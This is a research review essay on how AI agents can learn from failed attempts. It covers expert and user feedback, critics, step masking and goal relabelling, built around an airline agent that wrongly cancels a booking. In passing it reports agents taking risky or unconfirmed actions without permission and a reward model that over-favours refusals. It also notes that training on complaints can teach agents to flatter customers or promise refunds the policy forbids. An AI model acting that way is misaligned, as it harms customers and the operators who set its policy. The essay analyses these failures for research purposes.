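Reviewers can also approve flags that are wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 51% of the false criticisms and 40% of the omissions, and they objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If a quarter of an airline's flags were false and its reviewers performed like this, about 15% of the flags they approved would still be false. Those false flags would do more damage if training gave them extra weight for severity. The data scientists in *Counsel* may well be more careful, since they gave similar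 verdicts on the trajectories that all three labelled (alpha 0.78).

### Why not ask the user?

Users cost less than specialists and already know what they wanted, but they miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that was using a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The participants were running three tasks at once, which probably made the results worse. In a later study, a clearer display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

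Domain experts can still miss serious flaws. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals a model's analyses of marketing data. They warned the participants that the analyses often contained mistakes and offered the best three reviewers a $6 bonus on top of $8, but every participant missed some of the serious flaws. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, even though spotting this depended more on marketing knowledge than technical knowledge. Splitting the analysis into separate steps helped with one simple flaw, where the model had tested a single price instead of a range. Eight of nine people in a second group noticed it in that format, compared with five of the original ten, who read ordinary paragraphs.

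Neither study compared users with experts on the same failures, so the claim that experts see what users miss is plausible but not well tested. It is most plausible for errors that users can't check. A customer who is told that her ticket is non-refundable may believe it, whereas a reservations specialist would know that the rule doesn't apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has patterns that can be learned and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Reservations staff have both for ordinary cancellations, but probably not for a situation they see once in five years.

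### Hindsight

Experts usually know how the attempt ended, which can make a reasonable decision look like a mistake. Suppose the agent had told the customer she could wait a day to decide, and the fare had then doubled. A reviewer who knew about the increase might blame the advice, although the agent's record contained no sign of it. Qi and colleagues' annotators saw the final outcome, and the reviewers in *Counsel* could read the later steps, but the model judges could not.

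Asking for evidence reduces the problem. In a smaller study of individual errors, Qi and colleagues told annotators to judge each step by the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, and rejected vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track". A developer could also hide later steps until the expert has judged the current one. The expert could still flag the mistake at step 5, because the agent already had the policy and knew what the customer had agreed to. But the expert would need hindsight to judge its severity, since the loss depended on the new fare.

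### Where to spend the experts' time

Model judges can do much of the reading if people handle the cases the judges can't agree on. For *ReCast* (2026), three models each chose one step as the cause of a failure, and a step became the label if at least two models chose it. This labeled 1,112 of 1,496 failures and left 384 for people. At the same rate, the airline's 1,000 hours would fall to about 260.

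But model judges can agree on the wrong step. Qi and colleagues gave their three models the correct outcome, yet on the programming tasks even the best one matched the human label only 55.8% of the time. So people should check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree. If they overturn 10 labels out of 200, the error rate for those cases is about 5%, and probably between 2.5% and 9%.

Double annotation of part of the sample is worth the cost because it reveals which instructions people read differently. In *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looking for critical failures in how-to instructions initially had very low agreement, with an alpha of 0.273. The researchers then improved the training materials and added more examples of the boundary between a harmless variation and a critical failure. Having three annotators label 200 items cost $3,600, or $6 per judgement.

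If trained annotators still disagree, a developer can keep the disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. For example, In and colleagues record the share of experts who blamed each step. A step that all three experts blamed is a safer training target than a step that only one blamed.

To find errors that every judge missed, experts have to look beyond the judges' flags. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), two models from different families proposed as many candidate errors as they could, and two experts then read the whole trajectory, checked the proposals and added any errors the models had missed. This takes experts longer than reviewing flags, so an airline might reserve it for a random sample that includes conversations no judge had flagged.

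## Can user satisfaction replace expert labels?

User reactions are much cheaper than expert flags, and some developers already train on them, including Cursor, which makes a coding tool. They can show that something went wrong, and sometimes what the user wanted instead. But they rarely identify the critical step or how severe the error was, and they are unreliable for any single attempt. Nobody seems to have trained the same agent separately on user reactions and on expert flags, so the two can only be compared indirectly.

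Satisfaction signals can be explicit, like a star rating, or inferred from what users write and do. The lost booking could produce several of them:

| Signal | In the lost booking | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | One star | She may be rating the fares |
| Complaint | She wants her old booking back | Customers also complain when the agent follows the policy correctly |
| Repeated request | She asks again to fly home on 26 May | Some customers repeat a request because their plans changed |
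| Reverted work | Staff reinstate the booking by hand | If staff can't do this, the log shows no reversal |

### Who leaves a rating

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Their framework, PULSE, shows a five-star scale in the chat window whenever the agent stops after working on a request. If a user rated several stretches of work in one session, the researchers averaged the ratings, which can hide a failure. The airline customer might give five stars when the agent offers her the right flight at step 4 and one star at the end, for an average of three.

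About 15,000 people used the agent in more than 36,000 sessions, but only about 5% of interactions received a rating. The 1,747 rated trajectories averaged 4.07 stars, so at most about 540 of them can have received two stars or fewer. Ratings alone would therefore give a developer few failures to train on.

Rated sessions also tend to contain more user messages than unrated ones. Chen and colleagues compared the two groups on 15 features, and this was the only sizeable difference. In a random pair of one rated and one unrated session, the rated session has more user messages about 66% of the time. Agent failures and user sentiment looked similar in both groups. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that users who left no rating were equally satisfied, since users may stop writing when they are content or when they have given up.

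### Filling in the missing ratings

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings. A language model reads the user's messages and marks their sentiment, the type of task and seven kinds of agent failure, such as ignoring an instruction. Software counts the messages and checks for five actions in the version-control system git, such as a *push*, which sends code to a shared repository. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicts the rating from these 15 features.

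On ratings it had not trained on, the random forest's predictions were off by about one star on average. Their correlation with the real ratings was 0.29, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Three language models that read the whole session did worse, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23, and they tended to give lower ratings than users did.

Errors of this size matter less when the aim is to estimate average satisfaction. PULSE uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the average as

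mean(Y) + λ · [mean f(unrated) − mean f(rated)]

where Y stands for the real ratings, f for the predicted ones, and λ for how much to trust the predictions. If the model predicts 4.1 stars for rated sessions and 3.9 for unrated ones, and λ is 1, the estimate drops by 0.2. A model that is always half a star too generous does no damage, because the error cancels in the subtraction. The method does assume that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, which is doubtful when talkative users leave more of the ratings.

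Chen and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed their confidence intervals by 39.5% on average, which is surprisingly large. For this estimator, the variance can fall by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. A correlation of 0.29 would narrow the intervals by about 4%, and narrowing them by 39.5% would require a correlation of about 0.8. One possible reason is that the model had trained on some of the same ratings. If so, a developer should expect less narrowing on new data.

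Training needs a label for each attempt, so errors in predicted ratings don't cancel out as they would in an average. A developer who treated a session as a failure because its predicted rating was two stars could easily be wrong.

### When users and benchmarks disagree

When Chen and colleagues switched the agent's model from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, user satisfaction fell by about 7%, even though GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven related benchmarks. Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The gap was widest for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

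The paper also reports a weak negative correlation between changes in ratings and changes in benchmark scores, but gives it as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. The seven pairs of figures it publishes have a correlation of about +0.30. With so few points, none of these values differs reliably from zero, and a group could contain as few as 35 ratings. The drop in overall satisfaction is much better supported than any pattern across tasks.

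Judged only by the complaints inferred from users' messages, however, GPT-5 would have seemed the better agent. In rated sessions, users' messages contained evidence of unfinished work 46% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 35% with GPT-5. But GPT-5's users also sent fewer messages (13.5 on average, compared with 19.2), and fewer of their sessions included a push (45%, compared with 61%). Chen and colleagues think these users gave up earlier.

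### What happens to the work afterwards

A developer can also look at what users keep of an agent's work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used this information to train a *critic*, a model that reads an attempt and predicts whether it succeeded. They first divided 38,241 OpenHands conversations into 151,837 *segments*, each running from one user request to the agent's report that it has finished.

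OpenAI's model o3 then labelled each segment for 24 behaviours. Thirteen are problems with the agent's work, such as skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, including its sentiment and whether the user asks the agent to undo something. The other two cover infrastructure faults. The model had access to the segment and the user's reply, but not to information about what later happened to the code.

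For the outcome, Wang and colleagues measured *code survival*:

survival(s) = Σ kept(c) / Σ total(c)

The sums run over the *commits* c (saved sets of changes) that came from segment s. total(c) is the number of lines a commit added or changed, and kept(c) is how many of those lines remain in the final merged code. If the agent wrote 100 lines and the developers kept 75, survival is 0.75. The researchers traced commits for only 5,349 segments, about 4% of the total, because they left unclear cases unlabelled.

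The critic, a small model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict the 24 behaviours on every segment and code survival on the 4% that had a survival label. It could therefore still learn what failures look like from the other 96%. The best version counted a segment as a success only if all of its code survived.

Wang and colleagues evaluated critics by AUC, the chance that a critic scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts scored 0.45 when predicting code survival and 0.48 when predicting whether developers merged the code. Passing a benchmark's tests seems to be a poor predictor of whether people will keep the work. A critic trained on real survival labels reached 0.65, and adding the 24 behaviours raised this to 0.69.

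That last gain is fragile. Two other ways of turning survival into a training target gave 0.51 and 0.54 with the same behaviours, and for merged code the behaviours lowered AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. The behaviours helped more when the critic picked the best of eight attempts at a programming task. On 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, a random pick passed 57.9% of the time. The critic's pick passed 63.6% of the time with survival labels alone and 73.8% with the behaviours as well. The benchmark-trained critic's pick passed only 45.6% of the time, even though this test was itself a benchmark.

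The effect on an agent's training was smaller. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments and tested it on 500 tasks. The original model solved 233. It solved 231 after training on random segments, 239 after training on those the critic rated highest, and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived. The six-task gain from using the critic's ratings could easily be due to chance. The model always learned by imitating the chosen segments, so the experiment tests how to select good examples, not how to use failures.

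Some user reactions predicted the outcome much better than others. When a user asked the agent to undo or remove work, the success rate was 13 percentage points lower, though this is partly automatic because undoing code removes it. Frustration or complaints made almost no difference (+1 point, not statistically significant). Segments in which the agent took a risky action without permission had a success rate 5 points higher, so whether people keep the work is a poor guide to whether the agent behaved safely.

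The problem would be worse for an airline that copied this measure by checking whether the agent's changes were still in place a week later. It would count the lost booking as a success, because the cancellation would still stand.

### Reading complaints in a chat log

Most conversations have no code to track, so researchers have tried to read satisfaction from the text. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT. About 12.8% contained at least one of these signs. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators fairly well on satisfaction (kappa 0.69) and moderately on dissatisfaction (0.50), about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

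Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into 20,281 pairs of a better and a worse answer and trained three models on them. When GPT-4o wrote the better answers, one model's score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Most of that gain probably came from GPT-4o rather than the users, since training on GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts raised the score to 32.5%.

Complaints are much more common than praise. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Some of the negative messages came from users whose harmful requests the model had correctly refused. The researchers found and corrected 572 such complaints, roughly 0.3% of the 186,000 labelled responses they used to train a *reward model*, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores.

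This small correction raised the reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on test questions where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on questions where a helpful answer was right. The corrected model was much safer, but it favored refusals too often. An airline faces the same trade-off when a customer complains that the agent won't refund a non-refundable ticket. If training counts the complaint as a failure, the agent may learn to promise refunds that the policy forbids, or to flatter customers to placate them.

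Complaints can also go undetected. Annotators in Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled every user message in about a hundred conversations, and their agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the feedback they marked, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Praise could also mislead, because some users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused.

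In Zhao, Misra and Pandey's *TRACE* (2026), a system from Amazon identified every dissatisfied user without a false alarm. A plain prompt asking whether the user was dissatisfied did equally well. The test used 75 synthetic conversations, 60 of them designed to contain dissatisfaction, so the perfect score mostly shows that models can recognise open complaints.

Real dissatisfaction is harder to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a response. Models were scored on average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying response, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing scores 17.8%, GPT-5.1 reached about 26%, and the best small model reached about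 33%.

That small model scored almost as well (32.0%) when it read only ChatGPT's response and not the user's reply. The replies often showed little about whether the user was satisfied. For example, one dissatisfied user had asked for "10 more" ideas and then wrote "5 more". The dataset is small, but it has an advantage over most others because the labels come from the users, not from someone guessing how they felt.

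### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from user complaints. For each conversation with a complaint, GPT-4o-mini answered the original question again, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers.

On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, answers informed by complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons. They gave worse results in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, with the largest drop being from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

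Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They made 2,000 flawed answers by planting four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition, in good answers to 500 difficult questions, many about mathematics or code. A model revised each flawed answer with or without simulated feedback, and a stronger model, given the error, checked whether the revision had removed it. They ran a similar test on 1,000 real complaints.

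| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked a language model judge to choose between the two revisions without telling it what the error was. For planted errors that Gemini had fixed only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer 54.6% of the time. For real complaints, the figure was 34%. The judge seemed to reward improvements in style and to miss errors that Gemini had also missed.

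The results for planted errors are convincing, although Gemini handled most of them without help. Those for real complaints are weaker. The checker tested whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours revisions by a model that had read it. Human annotators also agreed with the checker much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24) than on planted errors (0.81).

Biased judging could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, but probably not all of it. The informed answer beat the one written from scratch in only 19% of comparisons when their scoring model wasn't shown the complaint, and in 48% when it was, which is still no better than a tie.

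Another likely reason is that many complaints are personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful in that conversation, but a model that learned to make every pasta recipe vegan would disappoint most people. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did no training, so it is still unclear whether filtered complaints would have helped in training.

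Both findings can be true. A complaint is useful for repairing the answer it refers to, especially when the model is weak or the error is hard to see, but it is risky as a training example for other users unless someone has checked that it applies to them. An airline can check this more easily than a general chatbot's operator can, because it has a written policy and a booking database. It also needs the general judge less, because it can test directly whether the agent rebooked the flight.

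### A rating, a complaint and a correction

Another experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues comes close to comparing satisfaction with expert labels. They varied how much the feedback revealed about 400 planted errors. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of them with no feedback and 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, which is about what a one-star rating conveys. It fixed 65.9% when the feedback described the problem, as a good complaint does, and 80.8% when the feedback also explained how to fix it, as an expert flag should. The feedback came from a model that was shown each error, so feedback from real users and experts would probably help less.

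The customer with the lost booking could describe the problem, which is enough for an airline to send the conversation to a specialist ahead of thousands of others. Someone who knows the agent's tools and the airline's policy would still have to provide the correction.

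## How can the good parts of a failed attempt be reused?

Before it cancelled the booking, the airline's agent had looked up the right reservation, corrected its own flight search and quoted the right price difference. Developers have tried several ways to keep such steps without penalising the rest. The next section covers penalties. Developers can label the whole attempt as bad, leave the harmful steps out of the training target, pair the attempt with a goal it did achieve, or use it to produce a new success. Each approach has beaten training on successes alone in at least one experiment, sometimes by only a point or two. In most of these experiments, a weaker *student* model learned from a stronger *teacher*, and much of the improvement seems to come from imitating the teacher.

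Simply mixing failures in with successes usually doesn't help. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), a student model scored 33.4 on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on 6,000 successful runs, but only 28.2 after training on all 10,000 runs, including the failures. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a smaller drop for harder training tasks, from 55.4 to 53.2, and almost none for easier ones. Those scores vary by two or three points, so the 2.2-point drop could be noise.

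### Marking the attempt

The simplest way to reuse failed attempts is to tell the model which ones failed. *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as Negative-Aware Training (NAT). Each training prompt asks for a correct or an incorrect solution, to match the attempt that follows. The model learns to imitate both kinds, and developers always ask for a correct solution when they use it.

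The training example would therefore show the agent cancelling the booking after a request to handle the customer's problem incorrectly. Training on it would make `cancel_reservation` more likely after that request, and the developer can only hope that the call doesn't also become more likely after other requests.

In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 attempted about 7,000 school mathematics problems three times each, using a calculator tool. The researchers then trained Llama 2 models on some of its successes and 10,000 of its failures. They compared NAT with training on the successes alone and with the same mixture without labels. These are the average scores on four mathematics tests:

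| Model and number of successes | Successes only | Unlabelled failures added | NAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

In the top row, most of the gain comes from adding the failures, and the labels add only 1.2 points. NAT's benefit shrinks to half a point for the larger model with more successes. The labels matter more on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that the model answers with a search tool. Unlabelled failures raise the 7B model's score from 55.4% to 62.4%, and NAT raises it to 65.8%.

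The wording of the label hardly matters. Two random strings worked slightly better than "correct" and "incorrect" (64.0% against 63.6%), so apparently the labels only have to distinguish the two groups. Finer labels can help a little. Separate labels for nearly right and badly wrong answers raised the 7B model's score on a question-answering task from 28.8% to 29.8%. An airline could use its experts' severity ratings in the same way, though the experiment graded answers by how close they were to correct rather than by how much harm they did.

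NAT depends on the quality of the failed attempts. When they came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5, NAT lowered the average in the top row from 55.9% to 52.7%. Even with GPT-3.5's failures, the student called its calculator incorrectly 7.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% after training on successes only. Its reasoning improved enough to outweigh these errors, but they would matter more in an agent that handles cancellations, because a wrong cancellation is harder to undo than a wrong calculator call.

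Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to NAT. In Lan, Bai and colleagues' *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025), a student trained on successes alone completed 46.4% of tasks in the simulated store WebShop. NAT reduced this to 37.2%, the same as adding failures without labels. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, NAT reduced the score from 61.0% to 54.0%. NAT did about as well as successes alone (40.4% against 39.6%) only on a smaller WebShop set with about 1,000 successes. NAT may have worked better in the mathematics experiment because the student mainly learned better reasoning from the failures there, whereas most of the task in a store is choosing the right action.

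### Masking the bad steps

A label on the whole attempt treats looking up the reservation and cancelling it alike. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (SRFT), instead gave each step t its own weight wₜ:

L = − Σₜ wₜ Σⱼ log π(aₜ,ⱼ | everything before it)

where aₜ,ⱼ is token j of the agent's output at step t. A critic model reads each failed run and marks the harmful steps, which get a weight of 0. All other steps get 1. The student still sees the harmful steps as context, but training doesn't reward it for reproducing them. If the teacher later recovered from a mistake, the student can learn the recovery.

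For the lost booking, the critic should mask step 5 and probably step 2, where the agent swapped the airports. The student would then learn to look up the reservation, spot the swap and describe the new price. It would also learn steps 6 to 8, which are reasonable once a booking is gone. It would not learn to call `update_reservation_flights`, because that call isn't in the record.

Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed programming runs by a stronger model and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different combinations of them. They tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The figure for the untrained model comes from another paper that used the same setup.

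| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failures | 27.7% |
| Failures and successes | 28.5% |
| Masked failures | 29.7% |
| Successes | 30.9% |
| Successes and masked failures | 32.2% |

Training on masked failures as well as successes added 1.3 points over training on successes alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. But the paper reports that two models trained the same way with different random seeds differ by about 1.1 points on average. The evidence is better for training on failures alone, which the researchers repeated. Three runs without masking averaged 28.5% and two runs with masking averaged 29.7%, so masking adds about 1 point there, not the 2-point difference in the table.

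The best version also trained on twice as many runs as the successes-only version. The source dataset had about 9,750 successes, so a version trained on nearly 10,000 successes was possible and would have been a useful comparison. Without it, the result mainly supports using masked failures when a developer has run out of successes.

Much of a failed run seems worth keeping. When the researchers read 20 failed runs by hand, they judged at most 24% of the steps to be going the wrong way. The critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, marked only 7.1% of steps in the failed runs as harmful. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it found 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. A critic this lenient would probably miss the cancellation at step 5, and the student would then learn to cancel.

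When Slinko and colleagues also masked the critic's flagged steps in the successful runs, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, below the score from training on successful runs alone. The drop is surprisingly large, since the critic had flagged only 4.1% of those steps. Differences between trainings may explain some of it, and many of the flagged steps may have been useful. Labelling the 5,000 failed runs with the critic cost $660, or about 13 cents each, which is far less than 20 minutes of a specialist's time. But a specialist who had already flagged step 5 could supply the mask directly, and nobody appears to have tested masks made by experts.

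*SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a text search for error messages, instead of a critic, to find the bad steps in a run. Training skips the steps that caused the errors, which improved results by over 2 points. The search would miss the lost booking, because the airline's software confirmed the cancellation without any error.

### How much comes from the teacher

In the SRFT table, training on failed runs with nothing masked raised the score from 7.0% to 27.7%, which is 87% of the improvement from training on successful runs. An accompanying article, JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, explains that a student learns from a teacher's successful runs both how a more capable model reasons and uses tools and which actions lead to success. Failed runs still provide examples of the reasoning and tool use.

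Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 16.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly more than the same model trained on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek more often inspected a file before changing it, and the researchers think the student picked up this habit. An 8-billion-parameter student gained much less from the failed runs. It solved only 3.5%, compared with 10.5% after training on DeepSeek's successful runs.

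An airline might see a large improvement if it trains a small model on a larger model's failures. It shouldn't expect one from training an agent on its own failures, because those failures contain only behavior the agent already has.

### Finding a goal that the attempt did achieve

An attempt can fail at one task and still be a good example of another. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) describes an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds that one is just above the price limit. The agent fails to find a supplier within the budget, but the record of its attempt would be a good response to a request to compare prices. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method that replaces the goal an agent missed with the one it reached.

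AgentHER first classifies the failure and discards runs with serious reasoning errors or nothing useful in them. A model then lists what the agent achieved, using only the tool outputs, and writes a request that these achievements would satisfy. The new request is valid if it passes two tests:

- The tool outputs support every factual claim in it.
- Two judge models from different developers are each sufficiently confident that the run carries it out.

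The relabelling model gets up to three tries to produce a request that satisfies both judges. If none does, the system can use one that only the first judge rated plausible, which weakens the test.

Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 17.8% after training on successes only and 26.5% with AgentHER. Across four models and two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 points. About 2.5 points of the 26.5% came from an extra stage that trains the model to prefer the new goal to the old one. Training on the failures with a note that the attempt had failed, much as NAT does, gave only 14.5%.

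In one control in Ding's experiment, pairing the failures with random requests gave 20.4%, which is still better than successes alone, even though most of those pairs must have been wrong. Some of AgentHER's benefit may therefore come from extra practice at using websites rather than from the accuracy of the new goals, although accurate goals still did considerably better.

The main danger is that the model invents a goal that the run never achieved. Three annotators checked 137 WebArena pairs that passed the confidence threshold and judged 2.9% of them invalid. Without the threshold, the error rate was 15.0%. The threshold also removes good pairs, since the annotators judged 38.7% of those it rejected to be valid.

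Relabelling the lost booking could produce an example that would teach the agent to break the airline's policy. A relabelling model might write, "Please cancel my round trip and tell me what the outbound flight would cost now." The tool outputs support every part of this request and the run clearly carries it out, so the pair is valid, but the policy forbids the cancellation. AgentHER might discard the run earlier, because it treats catastrophic misuse of a tool as a serious error. An airline would do better to add a third test that checks the new request against its policy. It could also cut the record after the price quote at step 4 and use what remains as an example of quoting a fare change.

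In *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025) keep the original goal and edit the failed run until it becomes a success. For the booking, this would mean replacing the cancellation and everything after it. The agent doesn't have to try again, but a person or system has to know what a successful run looks like.

### Restarting from the middle

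A developer who can rerun the task can use the student to find which of the teacher's steps were useful. Exploring Expert Failures, by Lan and colleagues, uses GPT-4 as the teacher, or "expert". The method restarts the student at up to five evenly spaced points in each of the teacher's failed runs and lets it try to finish the task. If the student fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the teacher's steps up to that point probably helped. The student then trains on those steps followed by its own successful ending.

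In a simulation of the booking, the student might restart after step 4, call `update_reservation_flights` and succeed, so the first four steps could be reused as the start of a successful attempt. If it restarted at any point after step 5, it would fail, because no tool can restore the reservation. The method would therefore leave out the cancellation without anyone flagging it.

Restarts can also teach the student to recover from mistakes. If the student succeeds from one point and fails from the next, the teacher probably did something harmful in between. The method then looks for a later restart that succeeded and trains the student on the steps that corrected the problem. In one WebShop run, GPT-3.5 chose a table lamp for a customer who wanted a wall lamp, noticed the mistake and went back to the search page. Lan and colleagues' student could complete that task from the beginning but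 not from the table lamp's page.

The student completed 58.4% of WebShop tasks with this method, compared with 53.6% when it made the same number of attempts, all from the beginning, and trained on the successes. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 68.5% and 62.5%. Adding runs by the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the WebShop result to 62.0%, but also nearly doubled the number of attempts.

A single restart is weak evidence about any one step. If the student has a 50% chance of success from each of two neighbouring points, it will succeed from the earlier one and fail from the later one a quarter of the time by chance. Misjudging a step in this way does limited damage, because the student trains only on steps that led to a success.

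### Retrying with advice

Some failures have no obvious bad step to mask or avoid. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that skips a relevant file early and later makes its edits in the wrong order. The system reads all the failed runs of a task, along with the correct fix, and writes general advice for approaching such problems. A second model rejects advice that reveals the fix. The teacher then retries the task with the advice, and the advice is removed from any successful run before the student trains on it. For the booking, the advice might be that before replacing a reservation, the agent should look for a tool that can change it.

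The teacher had failed all five attempts at 832 of 2,401 programming tasks, but it solved over 26% of these when given the advice. Training on these new successes as well as the original ones raised a small student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.6% to 66.2%. With the same number of extra attempts but no advice, the student scored 63.0%. The teacher solved more of the failed tasks with hints about the specific problem than with general advice, but the student trained on the runs with hints scored only 63.8%. This suggests that a successful retry is more useful for training when the teacher had to find the solution itself.

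Commercial developers also correct failures. According to the technical report for the language model *Motif 3* (2026), its developers found decisions in failed runs that an early version of the model tended to get wrong, created similar situations, and added corrected actions to the training data.

### Practising on failures

Reinforcement learning can also use old failures as hints or as guides to what the agent should practise. Training still penalises new attempts that fail.

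*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses failed solutions as hints for problems on which every attempt in a GRPO group might otherwise fail. It gives four of the eight attempts a stronger model's failed solution, with a warning that the solution may contain mistakes. If one of those attempts succeeds, the group provides a training signal again. The share of attempts that get a hint gradually falls to zero, so that the model learns to solve problems without one.

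On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4% with ReflectRL, compared with 37.0% with GRPO. Failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 helped most, the model's own helped a little, and those by a weaker model made its answers worse. The paper also reports large gains on general knowledge and science questions, but some of the gain may come from answering in the right format, because the GRPO model scored only 22.5% on one multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%.

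Bi and colleagues did not test agents. An airline could have the agent read the record of the lost booking before half of its simulated attempts. The doubled fare at step 6 would be a strong clue that cancelling was a bad idea.

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to decide what the agent should practise. One model looks for recurring mistakes in recent failures. Another writes new tasks that test for those mistakes, each based on a sequence of tool calls that works in the simulator. The agent trains on these tasks with GRPO, and the process repeats with its new failures. After the lost booking, the agent might train on tasks in which a customer wants to change one part of a reservation and would lose money if the agent cancelled the rest.

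The researchers tested this on τ²-Bench's retail tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Starting model | Before | Training on general tasks | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuned on retail conversations | 74.3% | 68.1% | 78.1% |

General practice made the fine-tuned model worse, partly because the model started repeating tool calls. Failures early in training often involved a missing action, while later ones included acting without the customer's confirmation, as the airline's agent did. This result is the most relevant to the booking example because the tasks involve customers, tools and a written policy. However, it covers one small model in one simulated shop, and SENTINEL can only target mistakes that the agent makes during training.

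### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | When it would teach the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | A verdict on each attempt and fairly good failures | The verdict is wrong, or the bad habit spreads beyond its label |
| SRFT | A critic or expert who can find the harmful steps | The critic misses the cancellation |
| AgentHER | Full tool outputs and two judges | The new goal is one the policy forbids |
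| Exploring Expert Failures | A stronger agent's failures, a verifier, and a simulator that can restart from any step | The verifier accepts a run with a harmful step in it |
| ReflectRL | A stronger model's failures, a verifier and repeated attempts | The agent copies the hint and the verifier doesn't notice |
| SENTINEL | A simulator, a verifier, and models that can diagnose failures and write tasks | The model solution for a new task breaks the policy |

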